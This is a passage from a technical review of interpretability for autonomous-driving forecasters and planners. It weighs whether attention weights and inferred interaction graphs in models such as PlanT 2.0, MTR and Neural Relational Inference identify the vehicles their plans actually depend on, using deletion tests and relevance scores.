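Their comparison of training runs is more convincing. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. When they repeated a forecast with the same trained network, the neighbours that helped were consistent. Between the five networks, the helpful neighbours differed almost as much as if they had been chosen at random for each one. The real drivers' reactions were the same in every run, so most of these networks must have been using at least some neighbours for accidental reasons.

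Jost and colleagues made the same comparison for MTR with the human labels. Causal agents improved its forecasts only slightly more often than chance, and non-causal agents were as likely to improve them as to worsen them. Jost and colleagues interpret this as a failure to prioritise the causal agents. But the comparison counts only whether a value is positive or negative and ignores its size. Even a perfect forecaster would have values scattered around zero for irrelevant agents, if only because of small numerical effects. The deletion test measures size, and in that test MTR reacted about five times as strongly to causal agents as to non-causal ones.

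However, some non-causal agents noticeably affected MTR's forecasts. Those that worsened the score in all five trained versions did so by more than 4 on average, while causal agents that improved it in all five did so by only about 0.5.

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce these reactions with an information bottleneck, a layer that penalises the network for passing on more information about neighbouring agents than the forecast needs. MTR's error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres on the full set of test scenes. The effect of deleting non-causal agents fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, and the effect of deleting causal agents fell from 61.7% to 58.1%. Jost and colleagues count both smaller effects as greater robustness, but only the reduction for non-causal agents is clearly an improvement, because deleting a causal agent should change the forecast and a recording cannot show by how much.

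## Whether a planner's attention picks out the vehicles that change its plan

Deleting a vehicle from a planner's input shows whether the plan depends on it, but the planner has to run again for every vehicle. Attention weights are available after a single run. If the weights identified the same vehicles, engineers could use them to explain why a car braked, or to decide which objects its sensors should track most closely. Most of the evidence comes from one family of planners that take a list of objects as input, which makes it easy to delete a vehicle and to read how much attention it receives.

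### A driver that sees only one vehicle

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these planners. The network represents each vehicle within 30 metres as one token, a vector it computes from the vehicle's speed, position, orientation, length and width. Two more tokens describe the route ahead. A summary token gathers information from all the others through attention, and the planner converts it into four future positions of the ego vehicle. Each vehicle's attention score is the sum of the weights that the summary token gives it over all layers and heads.

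PlanT learned to imitate a rule-based driver in CARLA and ended up driving about as well as its teacher. To test the attention scores, Renz and colleagues let the rule-based driver control the car but restricted what it could see. At every time step:

1. PlanT processes the scene, without controlling the car, and gives every vehicle a score.
2. The rule-based driver receives only the vehicle with the highest score and checks for a collision with that vehicle alone.
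3. The car moves according to the rule-based driver's decision.

They then expressed the restricted driver's score as a percentage of its normal score. For comparison, they repeated the test with the nearest vehicle, and with one chosen using PlanCNN, a planner they had built that receives similar information in the form of an image. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they removed each vehicle from the image in turn and chose the one whose removal changed the plan most.

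| Vehicle that the driver sees | Relative driving score |
| --- | --- |
| Nearest vehicle | 29.13 |
| Vehicle whose removal changes PlanCNN's plan most | 82.83 |
| Vehicle with the most attention from PlanT | 96.82 |

The driver did nearly as well when given only the vehicle that PlanT attended to most as when given all of them. It did poorly when given only the nearest vehicle, which shows that the task is not trivial. In one example, two nearby cars were pulling away quickly, and PlanT attended most to a more distant car that the ego vehicle would have hit without braking. PlanT's attention sometimes failed, for instance by going to a car close behind and missing the one that mattered.

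Attention and removal were applied to different planners, so the table does not show that attention works better. PlanCNN may react to the wrong vehicles more often than PlanT does. A fairer comparison would be to remove vehicles from PlanT's input and show the driver the most influential one.

The test measures whether attention is useful for safe driving, not whether it is faithful, because PlanT's own plan never enters the score. If PlanT attended to the right car but its plan did not depend on that car, the score would still be 96.82. A planner that brakes for parked vans, and attends to them, would score badly even though its attention correctly shows what its plan depends on.

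The test is also lenient in two ways. If attention goes to a harmless car when there is no danger, the rule-based driver finds no collision with it and drives on, so the mistake has no effect. And because this driver brakes for only one vehicle at a time, the test never requires attention to identify two at once.

In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) used a test that penalises false alarms. They showed licensed US drivers 409 short clips of CARLA traffic and asked them to mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car. At least five people marked each clip, and an object counted as important if three or more chose it. The score was average precision, which is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one. PlanT's attention scored 0.572, lower than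 the 0.630 from ranking objects by their distance from the ego vehicle.

Ranking vehicles by distance did far worse than ranking them by attention in the driving test, but it agreed better with human labels. Gupta and colleagues suggest that PlanT plans only a short way ahead and therefore attends mainly to a few of the nearest objects. The labels also include vehicles that might become dangerous but that a planner may have no reason to react to yet, such as a car that could cut in. Even when Gupta and colleagues ranked objects by how much removing them changed another driving model's plan, the ranking agreed poorly with the labels, with an average precision of only 0.466. Human labels are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a planner depends on.

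### The dispute over attention in language models

Natural language processing researchers had already debated whether attention explains a network's output. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and then use an attention layer to combine the words. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

They first ranked the words in each text twice, once by attention weight and once by how much deleting the word changed the output. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets.

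Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output, and when they searched for very different weights, they often found some that gave almost the same output. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network predicted a negative review with the same confidence. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the output, so neither set of weights reliably explained it.

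Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with removal convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas the network had learned to compute them together with everything else. An average film review has nearly 200 words, so it isn't surprising that some other set of weights gives the same answer.

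Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to give the original answers with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention could not move as far without affecting the answers, and the new weights were usually less informative. To test how informative the weights were, they gave them to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation and uses the weights to combine the words. In recognising diabetes from hospital notes, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the altered ones and 0.404 with equal weights.

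They also pointed out that some tasks hardly need learned attention. A network that classified news articles had an F1 of 0.964 with learned attention weights and 0.960 with equal weights, so altering the weights on such a task proves little. The same could be true of a planner on an empty road.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one identifies what the output depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who relies on attention for faithful explanations. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that the debate had not settled the matter, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as contested.

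Both sides accept comparing attention with the effect of removing an input. This test suits driving better than language, because a road with one car fewer is usually still an ordinary road, whereas deleting a word often leaves an odd sentence. Jain and Wallace explain the weak agreement by noting that when their network computes attention, each word's vector already contains information about the words around it. The same explanation applies to planners. In a simpler network without this mixing, attention agreed much better with another measure of importance, the output's sensitivity to each word. The average τ was between 0.48 and 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 with mixing.

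### Measuring relevance in PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared PlanT 2.0's attention with how removing objects changed its plan. This successor to PlanT also takes pedestrians, traffic lights and stationary obstacles as input, and its view extends up to 100 metres ahead and 50 metres behind. In each of more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and reran the planner.

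If $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned speed with every object present and $v_o$ the planned speed without object $o$, the object's relevance is

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}} - v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\; \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right).$$

Here $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between the path points planned with and without the object. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. The maximum is there because a planner can respond to the same slow car either by braking or by steering around it. Here are some invented cases:

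| Object removed | Change in speed | Shift of path | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow car ahead, no room to pass | 5.0 m/s | 0.2 m | 2.5 |
| Slow car ahead, next lane free | 0.4 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.6 |
| Car in the next lane | 1.6 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.8 |

The first two cars are relevant and the third is not, although removing it does change the plan.

The divisors of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 metres are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 encodes each object's place in the input list, so its plan changes slightly if the same objects appear in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these meaningless changes and set each floor at their 99th percentile.

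### Turning 64 weights into one score

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways to combine the 64 attention weights that PlanT 2.0 has for each pairing of an object with an output token:

- *Last* uses only the final layer and averages its eight heads.
- *Sum* adds up the weights from all heads and layers, as Renz and colleagues did for the original PlanT.
- *Rollout* traces how information passes from layer to layer.

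Rollout comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the vector that was already there, so a token keeps part of its earlier content. Abnar and Zuidema approximate this by assuming that half of each token comes from attention and half carries over unchanged. With $A^{(l)}$ as the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ as the identity matrix, rollout over $L$ layers is

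$$\tilde A = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\left(A^{(l)} + I\right).$$

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a planner has two layers with one attention head each. In the first layer, the output token puts half its attention on each of cars A and B. Car A's token puts 80% on car B and 20% on itself, and car B's token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the output token puts 90% of its attention on car A and 10% on car B.

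| Method | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Sum | 1.400 | 0.600 |
| Rollout | 0.395 | 0.355 |

Last-layer attention makes car A look nine times as important as car B. Attention rollout gives them almost equal importance, because much of the information the output token received from car A's token had originally come from car B.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In the final layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout helped much less in a network that classifies film reviews, where the correlations with a sensitivity measure were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

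None of the three methods accounts for the values that the weights multiply or for what later calculations do with the result. They also treat all heads alike. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of language models, the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's final step introduces another distortion. They add up an object's scores over the two output tokens that set the planned speed and the 20 that set the path. Suppose each speed token gives car A a weight of 0.50 and each path token gives it 0.05, for a total of 2 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.05 = 2.0. If car B gets 0.05 from each speed token and 0.15 from each path token, its total is 3.1. Car B ranks higher, even though car A gets ten times as much attention from the speed tokens. On a single-lane road,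 other vehicles mainly affect speed, so separate scores for speed and path would be more informative.

### A rule that stops at the first drop

To separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez rank the objects by attention score and divide each score by the next one down. They find the first ratio in the ranking that exceeds a threshold $\beta$ and classify every object above that drop as relevant.

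Take four vehicles with scores of 0.40, 0.36, 0.10 and 0.09. The ratios are 1.11, 3.60 and 1.11.

| Threshold $\beta$ | First ratio above it | Vehicles classified as relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.40 / 0.36 = 1.11 | One |
| 2.0 | 0.36 / 0.10 = 3.60 | Two |
| 4.0 | None | None |

At a threshold of 1.1, the rule selects only the first vehicle because it stops at the small gap between the first and second, although most people would say that both stand out from the others. A low threshold makes the rule select fewer vehicles here. The rule selects exactly two at this threshold only if the top two scores differ by no more than 10% and a larger drop follows.

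The main results are for Sum. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the attention rule selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. The recall columns use a threshold of 1.1 and the precision columns use 2.0, the thresholds that gave the highest overall recall and precision, respectively.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one selected | Precision, two selected |
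| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | – | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The recall and precision in this table come from different thresholds. A higher threshold made the selections more precise but left out more of the relevant objects. Rollout was more precise than Sum but had lower recall, and Last was worst on both at every threshold. Last's poor result fits Abnar and Zuidema's finding that raw attention in late layers is a bad guide to which inputs matter.

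When only one object mattered, attention usually picked it out. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute the 98.3% result on single-lane straights mainly to PlanT 2.0's tendency to select the vehicle directly ahead. The model may have learned this from its rule-based teacher, which sets its speed according to the vehicle in front. A rule that always selects the vehicle ahead might therefore do just as well, but they did not test one.

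The tendency does not hold at intersections. In one example, the attention rule selected a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection and missed another that was about to cross the ego vehicle's path.

#### Two relevant vehicles

The recall of about 48% for two relevant objects may reflect the selection rule as much as the planner's attention. If the rule selects only one object, it can find at most half of the relevant ones. Recall would be 48% if the rule nearly always selected one object and that object was relevant 96% of the time. The second relevant vehicle could rank just below the first, as in the example with scores of 0.40 and 0.36, and still count as missed.

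On the other hand, the planner may really give the second vehicle little attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a scene where two slow cars block both lanes, and the rule selects only the car in the ego vehicle's lane. They do not give the scores, so the other car could have ranked second or last. A simple test would be to select the top two objects whenever two are relevant. A recall well above 50% would mean that the rule was the main problem.

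#### Many selected objects do not matter

The evidence from precision is stronger. At a threshold of 2.0, the rule selects a single object only if it has at least twice the attention of any other. On single-lane straights, removing the selected object made a sufficiently large difference to the plan in only 27.9% of cases. For instance, a car ahead that is driving faster than the ego vehicle may attract attention without affecting the plan.

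Precision may be low partly because in some scenes no object affects the plan. Attention weights must add up to one, so the planner has to attend to something even then. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez exclude such scenes when calculating recall but apparently include them when calculating precision. They suggest that precision is higher at intersections because more objects there affect the plan.

The results are compatible with the original PlanT's score of 96.82, although the planners differ. In that test, the driver needed to see one important vehicle at a time, and looking at a harmless one did not lower its score. Attention could therefore score very well if it found a single relevant vehicle in 85 to 98% of cases, even if it often selected vehicles that don't matter.

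Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compare how sharply attention and relevance scores separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones. They divide each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant objects in the same scene. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for relevance than for attention. This adds little evidence about whether attention identifies the right objects, because irrelevant objects have relevance scores close to zero by design, which makes the relevance ratio very large. Attention could rank every object correctly with much smaller differences between scores.

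### How reliable the reference answer is

#### Large noise floors

The noise floors exclude many changes that a passenger would notice. If removing a car raises the planned speed from 30 to 36 km/h, the change is 1.7 m/s, which is below the floor, so the car counts as irrelevant. A path can also shift considerably without reaching the floor, because the shift is averaged over 20 metres. If two paths coincide for the first 10 metres and then gradually separate to 3 metres apart, the average shift is about 0.8 metres.

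Setting a floor on effect size probably makes precision look worse than it is, because the test counts attention to a vehicle with a moderate effect as a mistake. It may make recall look better, since the vehicles that remain have the largest effects and may be the easiest to find. Repeating the analysis with different floors would show how much the results depend on the floor.

Noise can cause the opposite error too. Suppose a scene has 20 irrelevant objects, and removing each one causes as much random variation as reordering the list. The chance that at least one of them exceeds the speed floor is then $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. (The real figure is probably lower, because removing an object disturbs the order less than shuffling the whole list.)

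Lusvarghi and Gozalvez should be able to reduce the noise instead of working around it. They could run each scene with several random object orders and average the plans. If the variation is independent between runs, averaging over 16 orders would reduce it to about a quarter. They could also leave the removed object's place in the list empty, so that the other objects keep their places.

A study of Alpamayo 1, a model that drives from camera images and whose output is partly random, suggests that ignoring noise would be worse. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to erase objects one at a time from 210 photographs of traffic and measured how each removal changed the model's planned trajectory. When they repeated this with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the three most influential objects in a scene remained in the top three, and in one scene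 the most influential object was a tennis racket.

Panda and colleagues interpret the unstable rankings as evidence that the model combines cues from several objects, but random variation in the output could also produce them. Either way, a ranking that changes so much between runs would be a poor standard for judging attention. Removing objects is cleaner in PlanT 2.0, because deleting an entry from a list leaves no traces of editing.

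#### Removing or adding one vehicle

Removing vehicles one at a time also misses those that duplicate each other's effect, as with the two pedestrians blocking a car's path. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* gives a similar example, in which the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two cars approach, and either car alone would block the turn.

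In that paper, they solved this by starting with an empty road and adding one vehicle at a time. Either car alone blocks the turn, so both count as relevant. Their study of attention removes vehicles instead, so a planner that sensibly attended to these two cars would lose precision.

But adding vehicles has the opposite weakness. It misses a vehicle that matters only when another one is present. In the scene with slow cars in both lanes, the car in the next lane would not affect the ego vehicle on an otherwise empty road. It matters because it keeps the ego vehicle from changing lanes to get around the slow car in its own lane.

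| Scene | Relevant by removal | Relevant by addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two approaching cars, each enough to block the turn | Neither | Both |
| Slow cars ahead in both lanes | Both | Only the car in the ego vehicle's lane |

Removing vehicles in groups, or using Shapley values, would find both cars in both scenes but would require many more runs. Using both removal and addition, and reporting separately the scenes where they disagree, would take fewer runs. These disagreements are probably more common at intersections, where several vehicles can block the same manoeuvre, so the precision of about 50% there may be somewhat too low.

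### When the plan itself depends on the wrong thing

A planner's attention could match relevance perfectly while the planner still reacted to the wrong objects, because relevance is derived from the planner's own output. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who developed PlanT 2.0, looked for wrong reactions by editing the model's input. Their edits also show which kinds of fault could be detected from attention.

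The clearest case is the construction site, where the planner reacts to the cones and ignores the warning sign. Faithful attention would be high for the cones and low for the sign, so an engineer could see what the planner was using. But the planner also steers around the site when it is in the opposite lane or beside the road. Attention would help less with this fault, because the error is in how the planner uses the cones' position, and a high weight on the cones looks reasonable wherever they are.

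Once the ego vehicle has turned by 10 to 15 degrees, the planner tends to speed up despite oncoming traffic. Attention to objects is even less informative about this tendency. Gerstenecker and colleagues had included training examples with the ego vehicle slightly shifted and rotated, which weakened the tendency but did not remove it.

No token represents the ego vehicle's rotation. The planner receives every position relative to the ego vehicle, so all the object tokens change slightly when the vehicle turns. Faithful attention to the oncoming cars might decrease during the turn, which would show that the planner had stopped using them, but attention could not show what the planner was relying on instead.

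PlanT 2.0 also appears to use the speed limit in an unintended way, to infer its own speed, which it does not receive as input. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. Attention to the speed limit's token might reveal this reliance, but researchers who score only the objects would miss it.

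In the most dangerous example, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the ego vehicle to different distances from that car. At more than 6 metres, PlanT 2.0 sensibly planned to slow down more as the distance shrank. Below 6 metres, it planned to drive at 36 km/h, straight into the other car.

They trace this to how CARLA runs the scene. The parked cars always stand in the same distinctive arrangement, so the planner learns to brake before any of them has moved. But CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to set when one of the parked cars pulls out. If the ego vehicle brakes early, that car pulls out late, when the ego vehicle is much closer than in any training example. The planner then treats the road as clear.

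In that situation, removing the parked car would presumably change the plan very little, so the car's relevance would be close to zero. If the planner attended to the car, it would be attending to the main danger, yet Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's test would count this as a mistake. Attention that faithfully reflected the plan would almost ignore the car. An engineer who saw such low attention in time would know a collision was coming, but the planner would still drive into the car.

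Testers could look for such faults systematically by making the same removals for the rule-based teacher. If removing the parked car changed the teacher's plan but not PlanT 2.0's, PlanT 2.0 would be ignoring something it should react to. An object whose removal changed only PlanT 2.0's plan would reveal the opposite fault. This comparison doesn't need attention weights, but any mistakes the teacher makes would affect the results.

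Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend correcting the faults by training with new kinds of obstacle, less predictable timing in CARLA's scenes and a teacher that does not always follow the same path. For the rotation shortcut, they suggest shifting and rotating the car more aggressively in the training examples.

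## Models that output an interaction graph

Some models output an interaction graph, in which an arrow, or edge, from agent A to agent B means that A influences B. With these models, a tester doesn't have to combine attention weights into a score and choose a cut-off. If a simulator produced the scene, the tester can compare the model's graph with the true one. Edge accuracy is the share of possible edges that the model gets right.

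### Neural Relational Inference

Most of these models descend from Neural Relational Inference, one of the two methods that McDuff and colleagues tried on CausalCity. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, designed it to work out interactions from movements alone, without any examples of correct graphs. It consists of two networks that train together:

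1. The encoder receives the tracks of all objects. For every ordered pair, it computes the probability of each of $K$ edge types and draws one of them. Information passes between the objects before this decision, so the type of one edge can depend on what the other objects are doing.
2. The decoder receives the resulting graph and the objects' current positions and velocities, and predicts the next time step.

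If $x_j^t$ is the state of object $j$ at step $t$, the decoder's prediction is

$$\hat x_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + f\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ij,k}\, f_k(x_i^t, x_j^t)\Big),$$

where $z_{ij,k}$ is 1 if the edge from $i$ to $j$ has type $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each edge type has its own small network $f_k$, which computes a message from the sender to the receiver. The user can also fix one type as "no edge", which carries no message. A graph that groups the pairs sensibly makes the decoder's predictions more accurate, and this is the only reason for the encoder to find the true one.

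The decoder might also learn to ignore the graph. Over a single time step, most objects move in nearly a straight line whatever forces act on them, so the graph hardly improves the prediction. Kipf and colleagues therefore trained the decoder to predict ten steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Cao and colleagues later did much the same with their sequence loss.

#### Matching the edge types

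The encoder learns without labels, so the numbering of its edge types is arbitrary. Type 1 may mean "spring" after one training run and "no spring" after the next. Suppose five of ten pairs are joined by springs, and the encoder assigns type 1 to four of those five and to no other pair. The same output is 90% accurate if the tester reads type 1 as "spring" and 10% accurate if the tester reads it as "no spring".

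Kipf and colleagues therefore score the model with whichever reading gives the highest accuracy. There are two readings to try with two types and 24 with four. This means a model with two types can never score below 50%. The tester should choose one reading for the whole test set, because choosing a new one for each scene would let random guessing between two types average 66% on scenes with six edges.

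#### Springs and charged particles

Kipf and colleagues tested the method on simulated particles. In one system, each pair of particles had a 50% chance of being connected by a spring. In another, every pair interacted, and the model had to infer whether they attracted or repelled each other. The graph differed from one example to the next, so the model could not memorise it. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

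| System | Correlated paths | Neural Relational Inference | Encoder trained on true graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Springs, 5 objects | 52.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Springs, 10 objects | 50.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Charges, 5 objects | 55.8% | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Charges, 10 objects | 51.4% | 70.8% | 94.6% |

Inferring interactions from correlated paths was barely better than guessing. When the objects were connected by springs, the model did almost as well as an encoder trained on the correct answers. It did much worse with charged objects, especially when there were ten of them.

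About a sixth of the edges inferred for the charged system were wrong, but these errors had little effect on short-term predictions. The model's squared error was about 1% higher than that of a decoder with the true graph at one step ahead, 6% higher at ten steps and 24% higher at 20. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles exert only weak forces on each other, so a wrong edge between them has little effect on the prediction. An accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that the inferred graph is right.

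### Driving scenes with a known graph

*Grounded Relational Inference* (Tang, Srishankar and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of model on simulated driving. Each scene had three cars, with six possible edges between them, and the front car drove at constant speed. In the car-following scene, each of the other two cars followed the one ahead, so two edges were real. In the lane-changing scene, three edges were real because one car followed the leader and the two rear cars influenced each other as one cut in and the other yielded.

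They wrote a reward function for each type of edge. The function for following, for instance, penalises a car for departing from the gap given by the Intelligent Driver Model. They then trained simulated drivers to maximise their reward under the chosen graph and recorded the drivers' behaviour.

The paper's own model keeps the encoder of Neural Relational Inference but ties each edge type to one of these reward functions. The form of each function is given, but the weights of its terms are learned. The model is trained to find a graph and a set of weights that give the recorded driving a high reward. One edge type means "no interaction", and its reward is always zero.

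The table also includes the score of an empty graph and a variant without the driving rules, in which "no interaction" still earns zero reward. The errors are root-mean-square errors in position along the road.

| Model | Edge accuracy, following | Error | Edge accuracy, lane change | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded Relational Inference | 100% | 0.241 m | 99.95% | 0.529 m |
| Neural Relational Inference | 66.7% | 0.047 m | 55.9% | 0.109 m |
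| Variant without driving rules | 100% | 0.120 m | 50.0% | 0.377 m |
| Empty graph | 66.7% | – | 50.0% | – |

Neural Relational Inference reproduced the trajectories about five times more accurately, but its graphs scored little or no better than an empty graph. It assigned the same edge type to both directions between two of the cars. In the car-following scene, a graph that does this for every pair can get at most four of the six edges right, which is the 66.7% in the table.

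The decoder can compensate for such a graph because it also receives both cars' positions. It can learn to send a strong message from a car in front and almost none from a car behind, even if both edges have the same type. The forecast may then depend on the right car while the graph wrongly shows influence in both directions. This graph would be unfaithful, as an attention weight can be, and the tester would have to delete a car to find out what the forecast depends on.

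Two features of the test made it easier for Grounded Relational Inference to get its near-perfect scores. The model received the same kinds of reward function that had produced the driving, so it had to recognise known rules rather than discover them. The true graph was also the same in every example of a scene, so a model could score 100% on the car-following scene by linking each car to the one ahead, whatever the cars did.

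Without the driving rules, the variant still found the right graph in the car-following scene, so defining "no interaction" was enough there. In the lane-changing scene, it missed one of the real edges and used a single edge type for all three kinds of influence, so the rules were needed to tell following, yielding and cutting in apart.

In Grounded Relational Inference, the edges also kept their meaning in unfamiliar situations. Tang and colleagues kept only two cars, fixed the edge as "following" and started the follower closer to its leader than in training, or in front of it. With Grounded Relational Inference, the follower always ended up behind the leader, if necessary by letting the leader pass before changing lanes. The decoder of Neural Relational Inference often failed to produce this behavior, as did a decoder trained on the true graphs. The latter result suggests that correct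 labels alone do not teach a model how an edge should affect a car's behavior.

For recorded highway traffic, Tang and colleagues could compare the graphs only with their own hypotheses. Grounded Relational Inference matched them on at least 98% of edges, but it had learned from rules that reflected the same hypotheses.

### Choosing agents to keep or discard

*RAIN* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds a selection step to attention. Soft attention gives every agent some weight, so the forecaster first keeps or drops each edge. It learns which edges to keep by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its forecasts improve. Soft attention then ranks the remaining agents.

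The true graph was known only for a simulation of particles, some charged and some not. In that graph, an edge connected two particles if there was a force between them.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Relational Inference | 85.5% | 78.6% | 64.7% |
| Version with a changing graph | 87.5% | 82.5% | 67.2% |
| RAIN | 93.5% | 92.3% | 80.6% |
| Classifier trained on true edges | 97.5% | 95.2% | 89.6% |

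Accuracy alone would be misleading here. Judging by the figures, only about a quarter of the pairs interacted, so a model that predicted no edges would be roughly 75% accurate with a recall of zero. RAIN's advantage is clearest in recall, although it still missed a fifth of the real edges.

Some of these missed interactions were between distant particles. In one example, RAIN discarded every edge and still predicted the movements well because the forces were so weak. Its reward depends on the forecast, so it learns which agents are useful to the forecast, and an agent that exerts only a tiny force is not. Whether discarding such an edge counts as a mistake depends on how small an effect the tester treats as zero, as with the leader 200 metres ahead in Intelligent Driver Model traffic.

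On nuScenes, choosing agents in this way and updating the choice over time reduced the min-ADE of four-second vehicle forecasts from 0.63 to 0.54 metres. The chosen agents looked reasonable in the examples Li and colleagues plotted, but the recorded traffic had no true graph to compare them with.

### A graph under an information bottleneck

CRiTIC, the forecaster by Ahmadi and colleagues that limits attention to a few agents, uses a separate causal discovery network to predict the links between agents. Like the encoder of Neural Relational Inference, this network passes messages between agents before it rates each link. The penalty for predicting too many links creates an information bottleneck, so training favors the links that most improve the forecast. In an extra task, the model reconstructs hidden parts of some agents' representations from linked agents.

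Ahmadi and colleagues base the links on Granger causality. One agent Granger-causes another if adding the first agent's past to the second's own past improves predictions of the second's future. This is a weaker condition than having a causal effect. In CausalCity, for example, a leader can Granger-cause its follower's turns without affecting them.

The table shows the average change in error, as a percentage of the original error, in their removal test on Waymo's recordings. CRiTIC is built on the forecaster MTR.

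| Forecaster | min-ADE | Change after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 0.339 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, keeping 20% of links | 0.362 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, keeping 4% of links | 0.389 m | 9.9% |

CRiTIC reacted less to the removals, but part of this improvement probably came from ignoring agents that matter. A graph that keeps only 4% of the links must leave out more than two thirds of the 13% of agents that the labellers marked as causal, if the links to the ego vehicle are typical. The higher forecast error is consistent with this explanation.

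Even with every link open, CRiTIC reacted less to removals than the other forecasters, so the graph is not the only source of the improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that training under the bottleneck had already changed CRiTIC's ordinary attention weights. The removal test therefore measures the whole forecaster and provides little evidence about whether the individual links are right.

### When a model learns to ignore other agents

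Neural Relational Inference is a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a short code and learns to rebuild the data from it. Its code is the interaction graph, whereas many other variational autoencoders used for forecasting have a list of continuous numbers for each agent. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2021), in *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling*, found that such forecasters can learn to ignore all other road users.

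The cause is a difference between training and use. In training, the encoder receives the ego vehicle's true future as well as everyone's past, and the decoder has to rebuild that future from the code. The easiest solution is to copy the future into the code. Other vehicles then add nothing, and the training objective penalises the extra information. In use, the future is missing, and the model has never learned to predict it from the other vehicles. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka call this social posterior collapse. ("Posterior" is the statistical term for the distribution of codes given the data.)

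To detect it, they used a form of attention that can give a vehicle a weight of exactly zero, and measured the share of surrounding vehicles with nonzero weight. They also tried two remedies. The first bases the expected code on the scene, so that using information about other vehicles no longer incurs a penalty. The second adds another decoder that has no access to the future and therefore depends on information about the other vehicles. The table gives the FDE for a single forecast on two sets of recordings.

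| Model | Vehicles attended to, Argoverse | FDE | Vehicles attended to, highway merges | FDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.3% | 4.17 m | 8.7% | 0.87 m |
| First remedy | 0.4% | 3.85 m | 5.4% | 0.83 m |
| Both remedies | 28.5% | 3.52 m | 15.5% | 0.65 m |

Forecast error does not always reveal the collapse. At intersections, the model with one remedy and the model with both had the same FDE of 1.27 metres, although one attended to 0.2% of vehicles and the other to 15.8%. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka explain that drivers' behaviour at intersections depends heavily on location, which the map already provides. Error did differ in places the models had not seen before, where a model that collapsed despite both remedies had an ADE of 1.16 metres, compared with 0.92 for one that did not collapse.

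The share of vehicles that receive some attention is only a rough warning sign. In the Halting Car scene, ideal attention would go to one of 21 cars, and that 4.8% share would look like a near-collapse, while a model that attended to six outer-lane cars would score 28.6% and look healthy. Comparing the attention with a known interaction graph would distinguish the two cases.

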